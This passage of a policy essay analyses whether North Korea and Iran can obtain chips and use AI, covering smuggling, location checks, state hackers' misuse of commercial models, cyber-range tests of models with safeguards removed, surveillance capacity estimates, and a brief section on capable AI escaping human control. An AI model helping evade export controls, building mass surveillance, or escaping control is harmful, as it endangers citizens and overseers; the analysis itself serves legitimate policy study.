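800 × $3 × 8,760 hours ≈ $21 million

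Renting chips avoids smuggling, power cuts and air strikes, but it leaves the regime dependent on the provider. The provider can record who logs in and from where, and can close the account without warning. A regime might accept those risks for a short project and still want its own servers for secret work.

### China or Russia as supplier

China could supply North Korea with a hundred servers and barely reduce its own computing capacity. It could sell Huawei's chips, pass on smuggled Nvidia ones, or let North Koreans use a Chinese data centre. American licensing would have little effect on a deal carried out entirely inside China. There is no public evidence that China's government has made such an offer, and it may not want a neighbour it cannot control to have better AI.

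China is much less likely to supply enough chips to train frontier models, because it does not have enough itself. It has no surplus of AI chips comparable to the surplus Scud missiles a patron could give away. Epoch AI estimates that the United States has received 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 and China about 10%, including what China makes. Huawei's large data centre in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the biggest American one.

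Russia has more reason to be generous because it needs North Korea's shells and soldiers, but it is in a worse position to supply chips. It is under chip controls itself and buys many of its electronics through third countries. It has electricity to spare, however, and could house North Korean servers on its territory, where an enemy would hesitate to bomb them. This would need only a building and a power line, and outsiders might have trouble telling the site from an ordinary Russian data centre.

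### Making diversion harder

CNAS proposes location checks, and a bill before Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require a version of them. A trusted computer sends a coded question to the chip and times the answer. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km in a millisecond, so a reply that comes back in 10 milliseconds puts a limit on the distance:

(10 ÷ 2) × 200 km = 1,000 km

If a chip responds that quickly to a computer in Kuala Lumpur, it cannot be in China or North Korea. The method would also have exposed the dummy servers in the Super Micro case, because an empty replica can't respond.

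The main weakness of location checks is that a chip disconnected from the internet can't respond to them. The authorities would learn that it was missing, perhaps months later, but it would keep working. Designers could make chips shut down unless they regularly received permission to run, but Nvidia has publicly objected to built-in off switches, arguing that hackers could exploit them, and foreign customers might prefer chips that Washington couldn't turn off. Location checks also don't stop a regime from renting chips, because rented chips are where their owners say they are.

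For rented chips, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* favours "know your customer" rules, which would require providers to verify who is using their machines. Banks have followed such rules for decades, but North Korea has still moved money through them. The checks would probably work better against a large Chinese company than against a North Korean team using an American's stolen identity.

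More inspectors would help with both problems. CNAS calculated that smugglers probably made $140 million in three reported cases, while the bureau's enforcement budget was $55 million. Congress has since approved another $44 million, Gerut reports, and the administration wants to double its export control staff. But higher seizure rates would most hinder buyers who need huge quantities. If customs officers caught half of all smuggled chips, a regime that needed 800 could order 1,600.

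## What North Korea and Iran can do with AI now

According to premise 4, a sanctioned regime could run and use AI systems. How hard that is depends on which of three things the regime tries to do. Using a foreign company's model through an account takes little more than an internet connection and a false name. Running an open-weight model inside the country and training it further on local data takes some engineers and a few chips. Training a competitive model from scratch takes experienced teams and tens of thousands of chips.

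### North Korean hackers and foreign models

The best evidence is about the use of AI through company accounts, because the companies that run the models can see what their customers type. Fortune (2025) describes how North Korean IT workers used Anthropic's Claude to invent elaborate identities, pass coding tests and then do the technical work once a company had hired them. OpenAI said in February 2025 that it had banned suspected North Korean accounts for writing fraudulent résumés and trying to recruit helpers. Other hackers used ChatGPT to make a fake South Korean military ID and targeted journalists, researchers and human rights activists.

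These schemes predate AI models, but AI now lets less skilled people carry them out. The Korea Daily's *Not just nukes* quotes an assessment that people who cannot write basic code or professional English now pass technical interviews and keep the jobs.

In October 2026 Microsoft described North Korean hackers' use of AI in *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026). According to IntelFusions' *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026), Microsoft rated eight groups on a four-stage scale. It put three at the top stage, where AI is part of the whole workflow, and none at the bottom, experimental stage. One of the top three is TraderTraitor, which the FBI blames for the Binance theft. In one week in June, its members posed as recruiters for three invented companies, each with its own websites and social media profiles.

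Microsoft also found more than 100 PDF files that another group, Onyx Sleet, had made as bait for particular targets. Going by the time stamps, the group produced dozens of them within minutes, so Microsoft thinks an AI tool very probably wrote them. A simple program that fills in a template could work as fast but would struggle to tailor each file. Onyx Sleet and one other group have also begun to use an AI hacking agent called ARTEX. Microsoft still judges that people direct all these operations.

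Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers in general as moving from early trials of AI to industrial-scale use. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Google had caught a North Korean group, APT45, sending thousands of repetitive prompts. APT45 and Onyx Sleet are two companies' names for Andariel, the group that stole from American defence contractors, so this report and the one on Onyx Sleet partly describe the same people. *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware* (Reddy, 2026) reports that in November Google described a suspected North Korean group that had used its victims' AI coding assistants against them while breaking into cryptocurrency firms.

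Several companies with separate data, including Trend Micro in *APT Activity Roundup 2026* (2026), agree that North Korean hackers use commercial AI. Their claims about how much it helps are less reliable, because most of them sell security products and none has published a comparison of the same group's success with and without AI. *North Korea Deploys Its Own AI Chatbot* (Dupré, 2026) mentions a belief that AI helped with the Binance theft, but TraderTraitor was already robbing exchanges on a huge scale in early 2025.

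Account records also don't cover anything hackers do with a downloaded model on their own machines. If North Korea's hackers switched to such models, they would seem to be using less AI.

### The Fountain of Wisdom

On 17 November 2026 the North Korean educational channel Ryongnamsan TV showed a chatbot called "AI Service System 1.0, Fountain of Wisdom". Its makers had displayed it at a technology exhibition in Pyongyang the month before. Dunya News' *North Korea shows off AI chatbot at IT exhibition* (2026) carries a Reuters summary of 38 North's analysis of the footage. An AI institute at Kim Il Sung University built the chatbot with a Pyongyang software company, Phurunhanul Trading. It answers questions about science and technology in Korean or English, and it translates.

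North Korea calls its Fountain of Wisdom chatbot "our style generative AI model" (Morales, 2026, *North Korea shows off 'Fountain of Wisdom' AI chatbot*). Analysts thought it more likely that the developers had started from an American or Chinese open-weight model, such as Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen. They inferred this from how much easier it would be, since the broadcast about the chatbot gave neither the model's size nor the hardware. Nobody outside the country has tested its answers.

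Kim Min-jung, who studies technology at a South Korean state institute, explained the shortcut in Radio Free Asia's *North Korea unveils AI chatbot, but puts ideological control before innovation* (2026). Somebody who has the files of an open model only needs to train it further on local data, which a few older chips can handle. The gaming card that North Korean researchers have reportedly used, with 8 gigabytes of memory, would be enough to run a small one. For a model with 8 billion weights, compressed to half a byte each:

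8 billion × 0.5 bytes = 4 gigabytes

A demonstration at an exhibition could therefore run on one ordinary desktop computer. Serving a whole university would take more computing power. 38 North's analysts thought the lack of large data centres could keep North Korea from deploying the most advanced models.

### North Korean research and weapons

North Korean scientists have worked on AI since the 1990s. 38 North's *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) traces the work through journals and state media. The government founded an AI research institute in 2013, and since 2018 many universities have started AI courses. Researchers have published on using AI to forecast droughts, arrange fuel in power reactors and check whether people were wearing masks properly during the pandemic.

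A 2022 paper with a clearer military use describes training a program to fight simulated battles by reinforcement learning, in which the program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn a higher score. The score depended on whether the program won, what share of the shells it fired hit the enemy, and how much of the battle it survived. 38 North took the battles to be small engagements with artillery, and considered the work still at a very early stage.

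The closest thing to a chatbot in North Korea's published research is much more modest than the Fountain of Wisdom. In a June 2026 paper, researchers at the State Academy of Sciences described a scaled-down version of GPT-2, a design that OpenAI released in 2019, which they had trained on Korean text to help a computer read handwriting. The largest GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights, compared with a trillion for Kimi K2. The paper shows that North Koreans can build and train a small language model themselves. They may be capable of more, since a state is unlikely to publish its best military work, but the paper is not evidence that they have a competitive model.

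Foreign contacts have helped North Korea's AI work. 38 North found that a researcher with the same name as the lead author of the battle paper had published with Chinese scientists between 2018 and 2020. Daum News' *Despite ban, North Korea's global AI collaborations grow* reports a later 38 North study of such partnerships, which continued despite a UN ban on scientific cooperation. Russia promised cooperation on AI in its June 2024 treaty with North Korea, according to NK Insider's *Overseas experts worry how North Korea might use AI*. Sokolin (2026), in *North Korean, Russian education chiefs agree to boost exchanges in AI*, reported that the two countries' education chiefs agreed in October 2026 to expand AI exchanges. The same week, Hou (2026), in *North Korean film delegation tours Chinese company known for AI videos, agents*, reported that a North Korean film delegation had visited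 a Chinese company that makes AI videos. The company said its visitors had a "clear intention to cooperate". Like the nuclear cooperation agreements that Fuhrmann counted, these agreements and contacts may or may not produce trained specialists.

Nover reports in *North Korea preps new kamikaze drones* that Kim Jong Un watched a test of suicide drones in March 2025, and that state media said the drones used AI. The claim is plausible because software that recognises a tank can run on a small, cheap chip, but a photograph of a drone hitting a target can't show whether software or a pilot was steering. North Korean troops have seen AI-enabled drones in use in Russia's war. An analysis in The Diplomat recommends that North Korea limit its use of AI to battlefield tasks like these while it learns how much AI training its infrastructure can support.

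NK Insider's *North Korea isn’t building the next ChatGPT. It’s building something else* argues from official speeches and articles that the leadership wants AI for national development and is not trying to build the best model. The products North Korea has shown fit that account. But a government that cannot afford to compete would also have good reason to say it isn't trying.

### Iran

Iran's leaders have aimed higher. In August 2024 Ali Khamenei told the cabinet that Iran had to master the deeper layers of AI, not just use it. Otherwise, he warned, other powers might set up an AI agency like the IAEA, and Iran would need its permission. A national plan from the same year set the goal of joining the world's top ten countries in AI within about a decade.

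Iran's results so far look more like North Korea's. In March 2025 the government presented a prototype of a national AI platform from Sharif University of Technology in Tehran. Officials said it used open-source software and would keep working if Iran lost its connection to the outside internet. They did not claim that Iranians had trained a rival to the leading models.

Iran has far more researchers than North Korea and usually ranks among the top twenty countries by number of AI papers, but its specialists can leave. The American think tank MacroPolo traced the careers of researchers who had papers at a leading AI conference in 2019. Roughly 3% of the top researchers had earned their first degree in Iran, but Iran was not among the main countries where top researchers worked. North Korea keeps its specialists but lets few of them learn from colleagues abroad.

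Iran's public computing is small too. Officials rated Simorgh, a supercomputer they unveiled in 2021, at 0.56 petaflops, a measure of calculations per second. Nvidia rates an H100 at up to 0.067 petaflops for the same high-precision arithmetic, so one eight-chip server comes to about the same:

8 × 0.067 ≈ 0.54 petaflops

Iran may have smuggled in better hardware since, but war has made it harder to use whatever computers it has. During the fighting in June 2025, the government cut nearly all internet traffic with other countries for several days. A hacker group calling itself Predatory Sparrow also disrupted the state-owned Bank Sepah and destroyed about $90 million of cryptocurrency at an Iranian exchange. The 2026 war was longer and reached the whole country, so it probably did more damage. Shutdowns also cut most Iranians off from foreign AI accounts, which gives Iran a practical reason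 to want a model that runs inside the country.

Iranian hackers have used foreign models for years. Google reported in January 2025 that Iranian groups were the heaviest users of its Gemini model among the state-backed hackers it tracked. They used it to research defence organisations and write deceptive emails. Iranians also accounted for about three-quarters of the use that Google linked to influence campaigns. In August 2024 OpenAI banned accounts from an Iranian influence campaign that had used them to write articles and comments about the American election. Most of the campaign's social media posts got few or no reactions.

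That October OpenAI described a more worrying group, CyberAv3ngers, which had broken into equipment at American water utilities. The United States links the group to the Revolutionary Guards. Its members had asked ChatGPT about industrial controllers and their default passwords. OpenAI concluded that they had learned little they could not have found with a search engine. That was a fair judgement of the models of 2024, but newer models are much better at hacking, so we can infer little from it about what the same people could do today.

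### Where know-how still matters

| Ability | North Korea | Iran | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a foreign model through an account | Yes, routinely | Yes | Records of AI and security companies |
| Running and adapting a downloaded model | Very probably, on a small scale | Very probably, on a small scale | State media, officials' statements, research papers |
| Training a competitive model | No sign of it | No sign of it | No known data centre of the necessary size |

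Satellite images help only with the bottom row, because a few servers are easy to hide.

A lack of tacit knowledge held up Iran's centrifuges for years, and the engineers whose rotors kept breaking had nobody to ask. That lack is a much smaller obstacle to running an AI model. The software is free, people around the world publish their mistakes and solutions, and a failed attempt takes a few minutes and breaks no machinery. A model that is already running can also explain error messages and write the corrections.

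This help is limited because people mostly learn from a model what somebody has written down, and because they can use AI in place of a skill without acquiring it. The IT workers who used Claude to get hired still could not write basic code afterwards. But a few competent engineers can set up a downloaded model for thousands of colleagues who don't know how it works.

Large training runs are more like centrifuge cascades, because some problems appear only at full scale. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model in 2024 on 16,384 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days:

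54 × 24 hours ÷ 419 ≈ 3.1 hours

Faulty hardware caused most of the interruptions. Each time, Meta's engineers had to find the fault and restart the run without losing much work, and a team that has only managed a hundred servers will not have practiced this. Today's models could write much of the software for such recoveries, so the barrier is probably lower than it was for Meta. Neither regime could test that without the chips, so a lack of hardware will stop them before a lack of skill does. On this evidence, premise 4 is true for foreign accounts, very probably true for downloaded models, and, for now, false for training competitive ones.

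### What political censorship costs a model

Althaus and his co-authors expected that fanatical regimes might weaken their own AI by forcing doctrine on it. The Fountain of Wisdom shows how a regime can avoid most of that damage. A notice on the screen forbids political and "uncultured" questions, and a separate filter appears to check each question before the model receives it. Such a filter doesn't change the model's weights, so it need not make answers about chemistry or programming worse. It will block some harmless questions, and the warning that users are "fully responsible" for misuse will probably discourage people from asking others.

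Training a model to follow the official line changes the model itself. Chinese developers have to do this, and Dupré gives the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre as an example of what their chatbots may not discuss. Yet the best Chinese models are only months behind the frontier, so any general loss of ability from this training must be modest.

In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 model to answer questions on about 300 subjects that China censors. Its scores in mathematics and reasoning stayed about the same, which suggests that the censorship had not weakened those abilities. But it may have affected the security of the model's code. In November 2025 the security firm CrowdStrike asked R1 to write programs and sometimes added an irrelevant political detail to the request. Serious security flaws appeared in 19% of the programs written without such details,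 compared with 27.2% when the customer was supposedly an industrial plant in Tibet. CrowdStrike suspected that this was a side effect of political training but could not prove it. The effect could matter more in North Korea, where the leader's name appears in all sorts of official documents.

A regime that trained a model only on approved writing would get a much weaker model. North Korea's doctrine, for example, touches history, economics and religion, so too little text would remain. Neither North Korea nor Iran needs to do this while it can download a model that others have trained on most of the internet. Each state can also give different people different models. North Korea's public gets a chatbot that refuses political questions, while its hackers use Claude and ChatGPT.

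## Whether AI behind the frontier would still be dangerous

The value of a nuclear bomb depends little on whether another country has a better one, because the bomb is just as destructive either way. The value of a chess program depends on what it plays against. The computer that beat the world champion in 1997 would lose to a free program on a phone today. Premise 5, that AI behind the frontier would still be dangerous, is true only for uses of AI whose danger depends little on whether others have better AI.

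Even a bomb's value is partly relative, since it has to survive a first strike and get past missile defences. Many uses of AI are somewhere in the middle, because better AI elsewhere protects a target only once somebody has used it to improve the target's defences. What matters then is the attacker's lag behind the frontier compared with the defender's delay in applying what the frontier makes possible. Suppose the attacker's model is six months behind. Against a defender who takes one month to act, and another who takes two years:

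6 − 1 = 5 months behind the defence

24 − 6 = 18 months ahead of the defence

A regime can therefore be behind the frontier and still ahead of its target.

### Falling costs and the leaders' head start

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why AI abilities spread. They start with the money a developer invests in compute, *i*, and work out the performance of the resulting model, *p*:

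p = f_a(f_h(i))

Cheaper hardware provides more calculations per dollar, and better training methods produce more performance from the same number of calculations. A given level of performance therefore costs less each year, so more people can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A given budget also buys more performance each year, which they call the performance effect, so the biggest spenders move ahead too. A new ability appears first in the biggest spenders' models, then in those of smaller companies and states, and eventually in models that an individual can afford to train.

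They report that the performance of AI chips per dollar doubled about every two years, and that image recognition needed half as much compute every nine months. Together, these trends cut the cost of a given result each year by a factor of:

2^(12/24) × 2^(12/9) ≈ 1.4 × 2.5 ≈ 3.6

Actual prices fell at a similar rate. The cost of training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, or almost fourfold a year.

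The price of using a finished language model has fallen faster. Epoch AI estimated in March 2025 that the price of matching a given test score was falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives newer figures for pairs of models on hacking tasks that both always solved. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, while GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released four months later, cost $6.12. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28, or about 45 times less. These are advertised prices, which may not reflect what the computing costs, and tasks that both models always solve are probably the easier ones.

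The gap is narrower for the best models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found in September that the best open model cost 60% as much as the best closed model and scored three points lower on a general index. Mozilla supports open models, but anyone can check the prices.

In the basic version of their model, Pilz and colleagues assumed that people could use only AI models they had trained themselves. They treated published weights as an exception and warned that publishing them is irreversible. For a poor regime, that exception now matters more than the basic case, because the regime can download a model instead of waiting until it can afford to train one. By the measure used in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), one downloadable model was about three months behind the frontier in early December.

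The more hopeful half of the argument is that the leading developers discover dangerous abilities first and can prepare defences. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government promptly, and said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public. Newer encryption standards do not have these weaknesses. Both companies plan to finish moving their systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

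Open models are roughly six months behind in hacking skills. If they were no further behind in cryptography, one might find the same weaknesses at about the time these two companies finish replacing their encryption. The lag is probably longer, because the companies used unreleased models, but most organisations will also take longer than two AI companies to replace their encryption.

### Cyberattack

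An attacker needs only one unrepaired weakness, and many organisations leave known weaknesses open for years. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers combined freely available hacking software with either cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The most prominent tool was ARTEX, which two North Korean groups have also begun to use.

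The NCSC said none of the weaknesses were new, and that standard good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were also noisy and easy to detect. These findings are the best evidence that attackers can do damage with AI behind the frontier, but they are also evidence that defenders could stop most such attacks without AI. They cover attackers in general, so they do not show how much North Korea or Iran has gained from such AI.

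Defenders are slow partly for reasons that better AI does not remove. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) summarises an argument by Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official. An attacking program can detect immediately whether it has broken in, and a failed attempt does the attacker little harm. A defensive program works on systems that people are using, where a bad repair can shut down the company it was meant to protect, so a person has to assess each change and take responsibility for it. When Chismon made this argument in September, software makers were already issuing fixes at record rates. Attacks had not risen comparably by then, but the NCSC was reporting such a rise two months later.

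Software fixes can even help attackers, because a fix shows where the weakness was. In a controlled test, Epoch AI had the open model GLM-5.3 study fixes to the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users. The model produced working attacks on six versions for about $1,000 each, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. A leading model that finds and fixes many weaknesses could therefore help attackers with trailing models exploit them, unless users get the fixes quickly.

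Well-defended targets are harder to attack. UK AISI built a simulated company network, called The Last Ones, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the open model Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps. The network had no active defenders, so the result shows only that Kimi K3 can sometimes take over a small, weakly protected system once somebody has given it a way in.

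By December, the most capable models had improved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. With their safeguards switched off, OpenAI's two Astra models broke through it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

AISI has also estimated how quickly these skills improve. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the length of hacking task that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months as of February 2026. On that trend, a model six months behind could handle tasks shorter by a factor of:

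2^(6 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 2.4

Two models released later in the spring performed above the trend, so the current gap may be larger. That gap could determine whether an attack on a bank with good security succeeds, but it matters much less if the target is a hospital that has not installed last year's updates.

States also have resources that criminals lack. The NCSC forecast that, up to 2027, only highly capable states would get the full benefit of AI in advanced cyber operations, and that most other groups would adapt models they could buy or download. RUSI, a London defence think tank, argues that if both sides have comparable tools, the advantage will come from what humans can still add, such as insiders. North Korea already has programmers working inside foreign companies under false names, so a mediocre model may be more useful to it than to most attackers.

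Iran has different targets. Computer Weekly reported that the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre named Iran, Russia and China among the states attacking British essential services. He said the agency had handled 200 incidents affecting those services and their suppliers in the first five months of 2026.

Cyberattacks are a poor substitute for a nuclear deterrent, though. A victim can fix the weakness after one attack, and an attacker who describes a weakness to make a threat credible gives the target a chance to fix it. A regime with AI behind the frontier could steal more money and disrupt more services, but it would probably not become much harder to invade.

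### Biological and chemical weapons

An AI model that gives someone enough help to make a weapon remains dangerous after better models exist, unless those better models offer a defence. Pilz and colleagues suspect that they may not. For example, even a very capable model of proteins might fail to find a cure for a toxin that a somewhat weaker model had helped to design. Some specialised biological models also need little compute. Training AlphaFold, a leading program for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-3, a language model from the same year.

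In May 2025, Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would substantially help people with basic scientific training to make such weapons. Open models, whose safeguards users can remove, have since overtaken Claude Opus 4 in general ability. Anthropic's decision was a precaution, though, and does not show that the model could give such help.

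A more direct test gave a less alarming result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which 153 beginners attempted laboratory tasks, some with AI models and some with only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with nearly 7% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. Like the Iranian engineers with their broken rotors, the beginners needed practice as well as instructions. But the trial used models from mid-2025 and tested beginners, whereas a government would use trained scientists.

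The stronger objection is that these regimes have had such scientists for decades. The US government says North Korea has a biological weapons programme, and South Korea estimates that the North holds 2,500 to 5,000 tonnes of chemical weapons. Iran, which suffered Iraqi chemical attacks in the 1980s, belongs to the treaties banning both kinds of weapon and denies having either, but the US government accuses it of breaking the chemical treaty. AI could speed up a state laboratory's work, but it would probably make a bigger difference to a small group with no laboratory experience.

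Fear of retaliation also restrains a government more than it restrains a small group. An epidemic is a bad weapon for a regime that wants to survive, because it could spread back across the border, though a fanatical regime might care less. AI behind the frontier could therefore be very dangerous in the case of biological weapons, but there is little evidence so far that it would let North Korea or Iran do anything they cannot already do.

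### Surveillance and control at home

Most citizens of a dictatorship have no rival AI to protect them, and the tasks their government wants done are not getting much harder. Pilz and colleagues point out that some uses of AI reach a performance ceiling, beyond which a better model adds little. By 2023 the best face recognition programs had error rates as low as one in 1,000 on one standard test, so a police force that has one of them gains little from a newer one.

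In March 2025 a UN fact-finding mission reported that Iran was already using drones and face recognition to enforce its rules on women's headscarves. It also described an app that let approved users report women in cars for breaking those rules. The BBC examined a phone smuggled out of North Korea that took a screenshot every five minutes and stored it in a folder the owner could not open. This method does not need AI, but someone has to review the screenshots, and AI could do that work.

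Language models could do much of the looking. Suppose a security service wanted a model to read 1,000 words a day from each of six million phones. Models read text in fragments, at perhaps two to a Korean word:

6 million × 1,000 × 2 = 12 billion fragments a day

12 billion ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 139,000 fragments a second

A server with eight H100 chips, running a small model with 8 billion weights at 40% of the server's rated speed, could read about 200,000 fragments of text a second. One smuggled server might therefore be enough to read the text from phones in North Korea, but the phones would have to send it in, and the country's networks may not be able to carry it.

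North Korea controlled its population for decades with neighbourhood informers and prison camps, so AI may add little to what the regime can already do. AI may matter more in Iran, where people protest despite the risk and use software to get around censorship. The AI's mistakes would also be less of an obstacle for these governments than for a democracy. Cameras that checked a million faces a day with one error per 1,000 would make about 1,000 mistakes a day. A government that does not answer to courts can question everyone they flag.

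Lagging behind the frontier would matter least to a regime that used AI to catch domestic opponents, but most of the victims would be its own citizens. Foreigners would be affected indirectly, because a government that catches its opponents earlier is likely to last longer, and so are its weapons programmes.

### A contest for decisive power

If AI comes to exceed people at science, engineering and strategy, the state that controls the best system might design better weapons and defences faster than anyone else, and perhaps overpower its rivals. Pilz and colleagues argue that even a small lead can bring a disproportionate reward in such a contest, because whoever outperforms the opponent wins. A regime with last year's model would be at a disadvantage, like a chess player relying on the 1997 chess computer against a newer one.

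A lag measured in months could also come to mean more. If AI made research three times as fast, the work done during a six-month lag would equal:

6 × 3 = 18 months of progress at today's speed

The tests on Zero Energy show that a small step between models can matter a lot, since one generation of OpenAI's models never broke into the network and the next did so in every completed run. A regime that depends on downloading models would always have the weaker ones from before such a step. North Korea also lacks the chips and electricity to train its own frontier models.

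It is uncertain whether superhuman AI would make any state this powerful. Research depends on experiments and factories, which take time even if the ideas come quickly. North Korea would still have nuclear weapons, and an opponent would need to find and destroy nearly all of North Korea's missiles before it could ignore them. Iran has no nuclear weapons, so a rival's lead in AI would threaten it more.

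A trailing regime could also do harm by losing control of its own AI, even if it had no hope of winning. Some researchers expect that very capable AI systems could pursue goals of their own and escape human control. Pilz and colleagues note that even if the leading developers recognised that danger and refused to use such a system, falling costs would eventually let someone less careful build one. If the leaders slowed down to work on safety, the gap would narrow. The damage an escaped system could do would again depend partly on whether the leaders had better systems that they could control.

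Premise 5 is therefore true for domestic surveillance and for attacks on poorly defended computers. It is plausible for biological and chemical weapons, but nobody has shown that AI adds much to what a state can already do. It is mostly false in a contest for decisive power, because a regime that stayed behind would lose, though it could still cause a disaster. None of these uses would give a latecomer a cheap and lasting way to deter much stronger countries, as a few nuclear warheads would.

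### Sabotage and non-proliferation for AI

The best-known proposal to apply nuclear strategy to AI is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper argues that no great power would let a rival build AI that could dominate it. The threatened state could spy on the project, secretly corrupt its training runs, openly attack its computers or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. If every government expects this, none should rush to build such AI. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. It presents this as a description of deterrence that may soon exist, not a call to attack.

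An important weakness of the nuclear comparison is that under mutual assured destruction a state retaliates after an attack, whereas here it would strike first to stop a rival from acquiring advanced AI. Such a strike would be closer to the bombing of Iran's enrichment plants, which delayed the programme but did not end it. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr questioned the comparison and doubted that governments could rely on sabotage to stop a determined rival.

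The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that deterrence also requires a government to know how close its rival is to superintelligence. The size of a data centre is a poor guide, because a better training method can make up for fewer chips. The government might therefore strike too late, or attack a project that was no threat. Supporters of deterrence can reply that nuclear deterrence worked despite bad intelligence, and that a developer who is unsure what would provoke an attack may be more careful.

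Threats of sabotage would also work poorly against regimes like these, because the threats are aimed at enormous data centres. North Korea cannot build one, and a hundred servers in a tunnel would be hard to find. Bombing the servers would risk a nuclear war to destroy about $40 million of equipment.

The other half of the proposal, non-proliferation, is more relevant to a small regime. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to track AI chips much as they track fissile material, with stricter licensing and checks on each chip's location. They also want developers to guard the weights of dangerous models as closely as governments guard weapons secrets.

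Chips suit this treatment fairly well, because few companies can make them and inspectors can count them. But the controls would have to be extremely tight. A hundred servers with eight B200 chips each have the computing power of about 1,800 H100s. Compared with the 660,000 that Epoch AI thinks smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025, that is:

1,800 ÷ 660,000 ≈ 0.3%

Safeguards that detect missing material work much less well for model weights, because a thief can copy the weights and leave the originals in place. Guarding weights is also useless once a developer has published them. Pilz and colleagues therefore recommend that developers give trusted researchers controlled access to advanced models instead of publishing the weights.

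For abilities that favour the attacker, they also suggest controlling physical materials. Companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers' requests, and governments can restrict laboratory equipment. A state with its own laboratories could get around some of these controls, as Iran did when it learned to make centrifuge parts. But a regime that had to buy the equipment abroad would again need front companies and middlemen, and investigators know how to look for them.
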